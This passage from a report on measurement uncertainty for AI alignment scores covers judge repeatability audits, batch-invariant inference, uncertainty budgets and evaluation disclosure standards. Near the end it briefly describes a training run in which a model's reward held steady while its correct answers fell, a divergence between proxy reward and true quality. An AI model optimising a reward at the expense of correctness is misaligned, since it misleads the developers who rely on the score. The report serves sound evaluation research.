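Deterministic inference is slower. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the overhead from about 62% to 34%. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a less favourable result, in which SGLang's deterministic mode reduced the throughput of Llama 3 models by up to 52%. Such slowdowns would matter little for an occasional evaluation but a lot for a provider with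 millions of users.

The documentation for another such program, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta. Its list of tested models includes many general language models but no reward models. Batch invariance also doesn't make different machines produce the same results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can alter a model's responses.

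### Zhu and Zhang's audit of a judge

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned to study whether a judge could predict from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be right. They first tested the judge as a measuring instrument, using pass criteria set in advance. It failed twice, so they turned the project into an audit of the judge.

In the first test, GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, received the first 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the steps in a solution and answered with one of two letters, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". Its score was the probability it gave to the "correct" letter. In an earlier version of the test, swapping the meanings of the letters had tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions. The researchers therefore asked every question twice, the second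 time with the letters' meanings swapped, and combined the results.

A tenth of the measurements were repeated during the same run, and each group of four solutions was ranked by score both times. The pass mark was a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the first and second rankings. The median was 0.40, and 29 of the 31 usable groups were below the pass mark.

The scores themselves had hardly moved, with a median change of 0.0067, well within the limit of 0.03. The rankings were unstable because many solutions were practically tied. GPT-4o mini had produced a mixture of right and wrong answers for only 16% of the problems, and the smallest gap between two scores in a group had a median of 0.0000000003. Repeating the measurements more often would not have solved this. In a simulation with 748,000 calls to the judge, the median correlation reached only 0.57, and none of 500 simulated runs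 passed.

In the second test, the judge ranked ten solutions in a single response. At least 24 hours later, the researchers resent the same 100 requests, byte for byte. They required the same full ranking in 99% of cases and got it in 78%. This criterion is severe because a single swap between neighbours counts as a failure. The judge picked the same best solution in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order.

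Zhu and Zhang first described this as overnight drift. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. They decided beforehand that a gap of less than 3 percentage points between same-day and cross-day agreement would mean no systematic change overnight. The gap was 0.5 points. A repeat over five days gave the same gap, although same-day agreement ranged from 78.0% on the worst day to 82.5% on the best days. The judge therefore had poor repeatability but showed no sign of drift. Such scatter requires averaging rather than recalibration, which can correct drift. A simulation suggested that combining the rankings from five calls would raise exact agreement from about 80% to 98%.

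The researchers then sent the requests to four providers and to an open-weight judge that they ran on their own server with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on. The table leaves out malformed rankings.

| Judge and conditions | Same full ranking of ten solutions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, same day | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, different days | 80.0% |
| Four-provider test, same day: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% |
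| Four-provider test, same day: GPT-4.1 | 85.0% |
| Four-provider test, same day: Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.5% |
| Four-provider test, same day: Mistral Small | 74.0% |
| Own server, no other requests | 98.7% |
| Own server, eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

Agreement between days was almost the same as agreement within a day for all four providers. Some providers return a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the server's configuration, but it did not help predict agreement. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day, and responses with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often than responses with different ones. 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint stayed the same.

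Results on Zhu and Zhang's own server weren't identical, although batch-invariant software should have made them so at any load. The reason is unclear. They tested one model on one set-up and didn't record the graphics driver version. Their result shows that heavy load can produce as much instability as they found at the providers, but not that load caused the providers' instability.

### How far the audit's results apply

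The audit involved 52,988 attempted requests, but its two main results rest on 31 groups and 100 repeated requests. Small samples don't explain the failures. The upper end of the 95% interval for agreement in the second test was only about 85%. The test required 99%, but this was unrealistic because even the researchers' own server fell just short of it with no other load. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that they should have measured what was achievable before setting the pass marks.

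The near-ties are a more serious limitation. The researchers had created them by accident, through problems that GPT-4o mini found too easy. When they instead gave the judge one correct solution and nine with deliberate errors, it ranked the correct one above a wrong one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the error. (Larger errors were not consistently easier to detect, so the ranking didn't measure how wrong a solution was.)

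Tasks with clearer answers can give much steadier results. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had three models choose a software function and its inputs for 150 requests, running each request ten times at temperature 0. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the requests switched between right and wrong across runs.

The audit also tested only judges. Its 78% is weak evidence about trained reward models, which don't have to write out a ranking of ten items. Averages are also much steadier than full rankings. In the second test, 1.4% of pairs changed order. If a judge's verdicts flipped at that rate between two runs of 1,000 comparisons, and the 14 flips were independent and equally likely to go either way, the win rate would typically move by about 0.4 percentage points. By comparison, the standard uncertainty from the choice of prompts would be about 1.6 points for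 a win rate near 50%.

### Which level of identity traceability needs

Zhu and Zhang propose three levels for describing how precisely an evaluator has identified a model.

| Level | What the evaluator can specify | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's name | Possibly the model itself |
| L1 | A fixed version on a provider's server | The provider's software, hardware and load |
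| L2 | A private copy of the weights, batch-invariant software, and fixed software versions and type of chip | Results under load, which need testing |

A score whose reference is "reward model X, version Y" needs L2, because other laboratories must be able to obtain the same instrument years later. A provider can withdraw an L1 model with a few months' notice.

L1 could be enough for a judge that serves only as a working instrument. An evaluator could calibrate the judge against a panel's values shortly before use, include the judge's scatter in the score's uncertainty, and check the calibration again afterwards. The score could remain traceable to the panel even after the provider withdrew the judge, because the calibration records would survive. L0 is too weak even for this, since the evaluator can't show that the model they calibrated is the one that produced the scores.

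### An open-weight reward model with a fixed hash

A reward model with public weights is well suited to L2. A hash is a short code calculated from all the bytes in a file, so laboratories whose files have the same hash can be confident that they have the same weights. No provider can replace or withdraw a copy on a laboratory's own disk. Sharing the file also avoids the large differences between separately trained reward models. But the score also depends on several things outside the file, which the hash doesn't cover.

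Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the template arranging the prompt and response can change the results greatly. This template is often in a separate file, which needs its own hash.

Numerical precision also affects the reward. Between 2 and 4, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/64, so a reward of 2.10 becomes 2.09375. Between 8 and 16, the step grows to 1/16. In theory, adding 8 to every reward changes no preference probability, but in bfloat16 it would move rewards like 2.10 into this coarser range, where two responses whose rewards differ by 0.05 could end up tied. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating and storing the final reward in float32.

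The surrounding software can have much larger effects. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the software for one cut off every response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so its responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before marking, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. The same mistake could make a judge's grades wrong. A reward model doesn't write an answer that could be cut off, but a limit on input length could remove the end of a long response before the model scores it.

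### Check standards and a rule for stopping

Between calibrations, laboratories repeatedly measure stable objects called check standards. A technician might weigh the same piece of metal every morning and plot the results on a chart, where a change in the balance would show up as a run of unusual points.

An evaluator can do the same by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of responses. The set doesn't need human ratings because it is used to detect changes in the scores, not to test whether they are right, so a judge that always overrates long answers would still pass. Zhu and Zhang's repeated set of 100 requests, with limits fixed in advance, comes close to this practice.

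The evaluator also needs a rule for when to stop using the instrument. Chen and colleagues' program aborted an experiment if the provider reported a different model identity. This check would detect an alias switched to another model, but not a software change that alters scores under the same name, so the evaluator needs a second rule based on the scores.

Suppose a judge grades 200 fixed responses from 1 to 10. In 20 initial runs, spread over different days and times, the average grade has a mean of 6.80 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The evaluator then repeats the test every week and stops using the judge if the average falls outside 6.68 to 6.92, which is three standard deviations either way from the mean. If the averages follow a normal distribution, a stable judge would cause a false alarm about once every seven years.

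A sudden change of 0.2 would almost certainly trigger the rule at the next check. A change of 0.1 would have only a 31% chance of triggering it each week, so it would take about three weeks to detect on average. Once the rule is triggered, every score since the last successful check is suspect. The evaluator has to find the cause, recalibrate the judge and, if possible, rescore the affected responses.

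Opposite changes can cancel out in an average. If an update raised the grades of refusals by 0.5 and lowered those of equally many medical answers by 0.5, the chart would stay flat. Separate charts for different kinds of response would reveal this, though more charts mean more false alarms. The evaluator should also periodically add responses from new policy models, because a software change might affect only a style that the original set doesn't contain.

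For a reward model at L2, the limits can be much tighter. With the same weights, template, software and type of chip, the scores should be identical or differ only by the small amount the evaluator has already measured under load. Any larger difference is a reason to stop.

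## Building an uncertainty budget for an alignment score

Retraining a reward model, changing its template or updating the server software can each change an alignment score. A reader acting on the score needs one figure for the combined uncertainty from all such sources. Metrologists calculate this figure using an uncertainty budget, a table that lists each source of uncertainty in a result and its size.

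### The method of the Guide

In the late 1970s, BIPM asked national laboratories how they expressed and combined uncertainties. Nearly all of the 21 that replied wanted a common method, but they didn't agree on one. The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement eventually provided one, and laboratories still use a lightly corrected version of it, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008).

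EA (2022), the association of European accreditation bodies, turns the Guide into a procedure for calibration laboratories. An evaluator could follow the same steps:

1. Write a measurement model, an equation that gives the measurand in terms of every input that affects it.
2. Correct the result for all significant known biases.
3. Give each input a standard uncertainty.
4. Multiply each standard uncertainty by a sensitivity coefficient, which is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit.
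5. Square these contributions, add them up and take the square root. This gives the combined standard uncertainty.
6. Multiply by a coverage factor k, normally 2, to get the expanded uncertainty, and report it with the result and the value of k.

For a result y with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, standard uncertainties u and sensitivity coefficients c, step 5 is

u²(y) = c₁²u²(x₁) + c₂²u²(x₂) + …

This formula assumes that the errors in the inputs are unrelated. If they are correlated, the full formula is

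u²(y) = Σ cᵢ²u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢcₖ u(xᵢ)u(xₖ) r(xᵢ, xₖ),

where the second sum covers every pair of inputs and r is their correlation coefficient, between −1 and 1. The second sum can be negative, in which case correlation makes the result more certain.

The Guide allows two ways of finding a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated observations. For example, if 16 readings have a standard deviation of 0.20, their mean has a standard uncertainty of 0.20/√16, or 0.05. A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate or long experience with an instrument. If an evaluator knows only that an error lies between −a and +a, the standard uncertainty is a/√3. EA notes that a well-founded Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation from a few observations, and it advises caution about Type A evaluations from fewer than ten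 observations.

Repeated observations also have to be genuine repeats. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked judges to grade each response three times and found that 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of an earlier answer, returned by the service that relayed the requests. An evaluator who missed this would have entered a repeatability of zero in the budget.

The measurement model is the step AI evaluators most often skip. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes a benchmark score as an observation that depends on the model, the benchmark version, the prompting, the compute budget, the judge and the date. It recommends stating the quantity to be estimated before choosing any statistical technique.

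### A worked budget

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer uses one reward model to score policy models A and B on the same 900 prompts, and A's mean reward is 0.42 higher. The measurand is the difference in mean reward that would correspond to the preferences of a named panel of raters, for prompts of this kind. The measurement model is

Y = d − bL + e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

Here d is the raw difference of 0.42. A's responses are on average L = 60 words longer, and b is the reward per word that the reward model gives beyond what the panel would. The last three terms are errors from the reward model's particular training run, the template, and drift. The best estimate of each is zero, but each has an uncertainty.

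Calibration against the panel's ratings gives b = 0.002 per word, so the correction is 60 × 0.002 = 0.12 and the corrected difference is 0.30. The correction is also uncertain. The sensitivity coefficient for b has a magnitude of 60 words, so a standard uncertainty of 0.0015 per word in b would contribute 60 × 0.0015 = 0.09.

| Source | Basis for the figure | Contribution | Share of the variance |
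|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Standard deviation of 1.5 between prompts; 1.5/√900 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Sampled responses | Several responses to each prompt | 0.02 | 1% |
| Retraining the reward model | Standard deviation of the difference across ten retrained models | 0.10 | 35% |
| Template | Changes of up to 0.14 either way with other reasonable templates; 0.14/√3 | 0.08 | 23% |
| Calibration to people | 60 words × 0.0015 per word | 0.09 | 29% |
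| Drift | Check standards stable to within 0.05; 0.05/√3 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Combined standard uncertainty | Square root of the sum of squares | 0.17 | 100% |

With k = 2, the result is 0.30 ± 0.34. If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, this is about a 95% interval, from −0.04 to 0.64. The interval includes zero, so the developer hasn't shown that the panel would prefer A. An error bar that covered only the choice of prompts would have been ± 0.10, and A would have looked clearly better.

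The budget also shows where more work would help. Using four times as many prompts would only reduce the expanded uncertainty from 0.34 to 0.33. Averaging the scores from four separately trained reward models would reduce it to 0.29.

Some sources of uncertainty overlap, and the developer has to avoid counting them twice. Part of the scatter between prompts comes from randomness in the responses, so the 1.5 in the table has to exclude that part. The developer can separate the two by sampling several responses to the same prompt.

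Averaging over templates is harder to justify than averaging over prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats different wordings of a prompt as a random sample only if they keep the task, rubric and answer format the same. For deliberate choices, such as the scoring model or scoring method, the paper recommends repeating the analysis under several options or reporting how sensitive the result is to the choice. The two templates that gave very different accuracies in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests asked the reward model to do different things, so averaging their results would not have given a better estimate of any quantity.

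### What cancels when one instrument scores both models

For a difference between two scores, x_A − x_B, the sensitivity coefficients are 1 and −1, and the full formula becomes

u²(y) = u²(x_A) + u²(x_B) − 2r·u(x_A)u(x_B).

Suppose retraining the reward model changes each policy model's mean reward with a standard deviation of 0.50. A reward model that scores A too high usually scores B too high as well, so the two errors are strongly correlated, here at 0.98. This reduces the uncertainty of the difference to 0.10, the figure in the budget. If two separately trained reward models had scored A and B, the correlation would be near zero and the uncertainty would be 0.71. Readers can't calculate the uncertainty of the difference from two means and their error bars alone, because they also need the correlation.

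EA gives formulas for correlated errors of this kind, which also arise when a technician calibrates two weights against one reference weight. For alignment scores, the error from each source cancels only partly.

| Source | Cancels | Remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | General difficulty, if both models answer the same prompts | Prompts that suit one model better |
| Reward model or judge | General generosity or severity | A liking for one model's style |
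| Template | A shift in every reward | A shift that depends on the style of the response |
| Calibration | The zero of the scale | A length bias, if one model writes more |
| Drift | Nearly everything, if both models are scored together | Changes between two scoring sessions |

A judge's general tendency to score high can be very large. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in benchmark scores at its default setting to an offset that depends on the judge. Most of this offset may cancel when the same judge scores all the models being compared. However, the paper appears to estimate the offset separately for each policy model. If so, the offset also includes any bias toward that model in particular, which would not cancel.

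Anand measured the two parts separately. Nine judges graded responses from 14 models, each run with three different sets of instructions, on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge's bias toward a particular system (a model with its instructions) stays the same however many prompts the evaluator uses, so only adding judges averages it out. With 30 prompts and one judge, the smallest statistically significant difference between two systems was between 0.58 and 1.24 points, depending on the set of prompts. With unlimited prompts, it would still be between 0.40 and 1.09 points. The median of 60 improvements Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points.

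Even these thresholds are a little optimistic for planning, because a true difference exactly at the threshold would reach significance only half the time. On the other hand, the nine judges included one that Anand chose because it was weak and one that was out of date, and six current judges agreed with one another more closely. The calculation also assumes that the developer is making a claim about judges in general. If the developer claims only that a system scores higher under one named judge, that judge's preferences are part of the measurand and do not belong in the error bar.

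Having judges compare two responses directly, instead of grading each one, helped more than adding judges. It nearly eliminated their disagreements about particular systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Showing every pair in both orders cancels this effect.

The example budget assumes that the errors from the template and the length correction are uncorrelated. They might not be, since a new template could change how much the reward model's score rises with answer length. When the degree of correlation is unknown, EA suggests taking the worst case by adding the two contributions before squaring. This gives (0.08 + 0.09)² for the pair and an expanded uncertainty of 0.41.

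### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Whether the budget should include the choice of prompts depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included.

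Suppose a model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80% on every run, but its generalised accuracy has a standard uncertainty of about 4 percentage points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder for it. If another model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, one run gives a standard uncertainty of 4 points for both benchmark and generalised accuracy, and ten runs reduce both uncertainties to 1.3 points.

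The usual formula for an error bar divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that this formula is valid for generalised accuracy but makes intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy. The researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could therefore correctly report that one model beat another on the benchmark without having shown that it is better at such questions in general.

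Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalised linear mixed model. It gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, and estimates abilities and difficulties together from the right and wrong answers. On GPQA-Diamond, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. It needs more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data. According to *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary for practitioners, the report recommends mixed models particularly for benchmarks that are not very large and for tests of many language models.

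The technique can also show whether more questions or repeated runs would help more. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Their results varied more from question to question on the task about small tables of data, while they more often changed their answer to the same question on the task about whether logical arguments are valid. More questions would therefore be the better choice for the first task, and repeated runs would be relatively more useful for the second.

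These results come from benchmarks that count correct answers, so no reward model or judge contributed uncertainty. An evaluator could include judges in the mixed model, much as Anand did, by having several of them grade the same responses. However, no statistical model can establish that the prompts resemble what users will ask. Generalised accuracy extends a result to similar questions, and a developer who writes prompts quickly may make them unusually similar to one another.

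### How many training runs a claim needs

The worked budget has no line for retraining the policy models because its measurand is the difference between two particular models. A claim that A's training *method* is better covers every model the method might produce, so its budget also needs a line for variation between training runs. This variation can be large, as Banerjee and colleagues found with GPT-2.

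Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calculates how many runs such a claim needs. For each method, the number of runs with different random seeds is about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true gain and σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. In Verma's own experiments σ was about 5 percentage points.

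| True gain | Training runs per method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Most developers could not afford 99 runs, so Verma doubts most published gains of this size, including several of Verma's own. Reducing σ is sometimes cheaper than adding runs. In one comparison, storing a model's weights in a 4-bit format happened to cut σ to about a third, which reduced the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7.

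The σ in the formula has to come from complete, independent training runs. The variation between checkpoints saved during one run and the uncertainty from the choice of test questions are different quantities. Estimating σ also takes many runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with three runs its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7. With Verma's formula, detecting a 5-point gain would take 4 runs per method at the lower end of that interval and about 480 at the upper end.

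The three scores don't look like ordinary scatter either. In the low-scoring run, the model failed to answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. If about one run in three fails like this, a formula that assumes a normal distribution gives a rough estimate at best. The experiment was still worthwhile because it showed that every effect of training data and training recipe the researchers had measured from single runs was smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

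In both studies, programs did the scoring using answer keys. The spread of an alignment score between training runs could be larger or smaller than in those studies, so a developer would have to measure it before using the formula.

### Uncertainty for a verdict

The Guide was written for quantities, which have a size. "A is preferred" has none. No verdict lies halfway between A and B, so a set of verdicts has no standard deviation until somebody converts the verdicts into numbers. The current metrology vocabulary does not even count finding such a property as measurement. It calls the process "examination". (Metrologists disagree about this, and some NIST publications use "measurement" for both.)

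In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) recommend expressing uncertainty about a category by giving a probability for each possible category. For a judge that may declare a tie, these could be 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for a tie.

Bilson and colleagues also compare ways of summarising a verdict's list of category probabilities in one number, where 0 means certainty and 1 means that every category is equally likely. For a verdict with probabilities of 75% and 25%, entropy, a measure from information theory, gives 0.81. A statistic that uses only the probability of the most likely category gives 0.50, and a variant of it gives 0.33. All three are legitimate, so a report that gives only "uncertainty 0.5" is ambiguous. Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on the full list of probabilities if anyone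 will use the verdict in a further calculation.

Suppose a judge gives model A's response a 75% chance of being better on each of 100 prompts. If the evaluator records only the likeliest verdict, A wins 100 out of 100 and the result seems certain. If the evaluator keeps the probabilities and the prompts are independent, the expected number of wins is 75, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 4.3. The win rate is a quantity, so it can go into an ordinary uncertainty budget.

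The 75% can mean two things. It may be the judge's confidence that A follows a written policy, which is uncertainty about a question with a right answer. Or it may be the share of raters who prefer A, which is itself a quantity that the evaluator can measure with a standard uncertainty, rather than a degree of belief about a right answer. A list of probabilities looks the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to state which meaning applies.

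The probabilities also have to be trustworthy for new material. In one example, Bilson and colleagues trained a classifier on a tenth of the pixels in 2020 satellite images of part of Scotland to recognise forest, cropland, grassland and settlements. It misclassified 1.2% of the remaining 2020 pixels and 5.7% of the test pixels from 2021 images of the same area. They also scored its probabilities on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than quoting how common each type of land is, and the score worsened from 0.08 to 0.57. A judge's stated confidence could deteriorate in the same way when a new policy model writes in an unfamiliar style.

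Judges' grades from 1 to 10 are ordinal, like Rockwell hardness values. An evaluator who puts a mean grade in an uncertainty budget assumes equal steps between grades, and should state that assumption.

### False precision

A budget can make a score look better understood than it is, because a reader who sees six sources of uncertainty and a careful total may assume that nothing important is missing. Every line of the worked example concerns how well the developer has measured the panel's preferences. If the panel likes confident falsehoods and the developer needs to know whether patients get correct advice, the table omits the largest error, whose size is unknown.

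Verma describes a training run in which the reward for a model that answers questions by searching held steady at 0.50 while its share of correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward combined correctness with other goals, such as keeping the cost of searches down. An uncertainty budget might have put the reward at 0.50 ± 0.01 throughout, which would have been accurate for the reward but would have given no warning of the drop in correctness.

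EA's list of possible sources of uncertainty begins with "incomplete definition of the measurand", and the uncertainty from a vague definition can often be quantified. Suppose the developer never specified the panel of raters, and the corrected difference is 0.30 with the original raters, 0.10 with pharmacists and 0.45 with students. Half the range is 0.175, and dividing by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.10, the same as the contribution from retraining the reward model. Reporting all three results would be better still, because each measures something different.

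That approach doesn't work when the measurand is clear but wrong. The developer could add a guess of 0.5 for the possibility that preference is a poor guide to accuracy, but the interval would still be centred on 0.30, and there is no reason to expect a difference in medical accuracy to be near 0.30 or even to have the same unit. The guess would also far outweigh the six sources that the developer can do something about. It is more honest to put a sentence beside the result, such as "Nobody has compared these raters' preferences with medical accuracy."

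The seriousness of the omission depends on what the developer wants to conclude. At 0.30 ± 0.34, the developer can't show that A is better even in the panel's opinion, and an unlisted error gives no reason to be more confident. At 0.30 ± 0.05, the objection is serious because readers could mistake a precise measurement of preference for a precise measurement of safety. Using more prompts and reward models would make that mistake easier, but having pharmacists check the answers would address it.

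Reporting only the raw difference of 0.42 with an error bar of 0.10 would be no less misleading than reporting the score with its budget, because it has the same wrong measurand and also omits uncertainties that the developer could have quantified. Some lines of a budget will be debatable, especially the Type B ones, but readers can change them. A reader who thinks the template matters twice as much can replace 0.08 with 0.16 and get an expanded uncertainty of 0.44.

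## What evaluators have been asked to report

A reader can replace a doubtful figure in an uncertainty budget only if the developer publishes the budget. To check a claim of traceability, the reader also needs the measurand, the reference, the identity of the scoring model, its calibration data and calibration date, and some indication of how long the calibration stays valid. Since 2025, researchers and government institutes have drawn up several lists of what evaluators should disclose. These lists are mainly meant to help outsiders judge and compare test results, and they cover only part of what traceability requires.

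### Where the proposals come from

Institutes from nine countries and the European Union support *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for independent evaluators who run automated tests. The network also ran the joint testing exercises on language models and AI agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the British member institute, links the guide's completion to a meeting in Seoul that July.

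The network's guide builds on the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and the guide still linked to that draft in July.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how the reports that companies publish with new models should cover tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The researchers came from organisations including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford. Three of them separately extended an earlier checklist, merged their versions and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Comments from AI company staff don't mean that their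 companies endorsed the standard.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 25 papers and interviews with 10 experts. It proposes that reports explain who carried out an evaluation, who paid for it, what access the evaluators had and who reviewed the work. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. The project is part of the EvalEval Coalition, a research group, and fills in its cards automatically from public databases.

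*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) is a position paper by researchers at five universities and Microsoft. They want evaluators to publish every test question with the model's response, the test conditions and the score, instead of only an average. They built an archive called OpenEval to show that this is feasible, and it holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Zhu and Zhang, by contrast, derived their 24-item checklist from the failures they found in their own audit of a judge, and no institution has backed it.

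These proposals are all voluntary. The two with the most outside input do not cover most alignment scores. STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and the network's guide excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Still, an evaluator could apply their guidance on judges to an alignment score with little change.

### What a laboratory would have to disclose

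The table matches each element of a traceability claim with the closest item in each proposal's main list. A dash means the list has nothing similar. The table omits NIST AI 800-2 because it is a draft that NIST could still change.

| Proposal | Measurand | Reference | Scoring model | Calibration data | Uncertainty | Date and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Capability tested and its link to a threat | Who wrote and checked the rubric | Base model and changes to it | Agreement with human graders or another judge | Interval for the score; number of runs | – |
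| Staufer and colleagues (Audit Cards) | Scope and goal of the test | – | – | – | Limitations, in words | When findings become obsolete; plans to repeat the test |
| Ghosh and colleagues (Evaluation Cards) | Constructs tested | – | Judge's configuration | "Scoring & validation", as a general heading | Disagreements between reports of the same score | Whether the model and benchmark are still maintained |
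| *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* | Every test question | – | Metric behind each score | – | Individual scores, from which readers can calculate part of it | – |
| Zhu and Zhang | Unit of measurement and the claim it supports | Answers with deliberate errors, where possible | Version, settings and, for private copies, a hash of the weights | – | Scatter of repeated readings | Time stamps |
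| International Network | Precise definition, with exclusions | – | Scoring settings and the judge's logs | Human judgements on a representative sample | Standard error or interval | – |

Existing reporting requests cover the measurand, the quantity a test is meant to measure, best. A written definition can still be wrong about what a test measures, and results on individual questions help to reveal this. The benchmark task bAbI 15, for example, is meant to test simple deduction with puzzles about which animals fear which. When the OpenEval researchers grouped its questions by how models performed on them, questions in the same group mostly had the same correct answer. In one group every answer was "sheep", and in another nearly every answer was "wolf". The scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, which nobody could have seen from an average.

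The proposals differ most on what evaluators should report about the scoring model. An evaluator can meet STREAM's minimum by naming a base model such as GPT-4o, but Zhu and Zhang rank that as the lowest level of identification. They also want evaluators to test how a provider handles each important setting, because the documentation can be wrong. In one of their checks, a model's response was 39 times as long as the documented limit.

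STREAM and the network's guide both include a comparison between the judge and people, which provides the kind of data a calibration needs. But STREAM requires only a measure of agreement. In its model answer, three microbiologists grade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. The correlation would be the same if the judge gave every response two points too many, so it can't replace a calibration.

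Three elements are missing from all six lists:

- **A reference with a stated uncertainty.** STREAM covers disagreement among human graders when they produce the final scores, but not when their grades serve to check a judge.
- **An uncertainty budget.** Several lists include an interval, but none includes a table that combines the choice of questions with errors from the judge, the template and the human labels.
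- **An expiry date for the calibration.** Staufer and colleagues come closest by suggesting that reports state what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a new use of the model. An evaluator could write a similar rule for changes to the judge.

### What published reports contain

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They considered these reports among the most detailed of spring 2025. Sixteen of 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports for some benchmark, eight of them in full. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and fully describing how the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

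The companies met fewer criteria on individual benchmarks than these combined results suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies could improve by adopting one another's reporting practices. For a virology test, Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported expert scores but no confidence intervals.

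The same virology test shows why details of the procedure matter. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct option per question. In the harder version that the test's designers recommend, where a model must find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report did mention the one-option format, but readers couldn't tell from it that the format might hide a difference. (The designers published their recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.)

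All three reports show what companies disclosed before the STREAM standard existed. The graders had also helped write STREAM, although they invited the companies to challenge their verdicts. Three reports from early 2025 are weak evidence about reporting at the end of 2026, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

Ghosh and colleagues looked at far more results in less depth. Their database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

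| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
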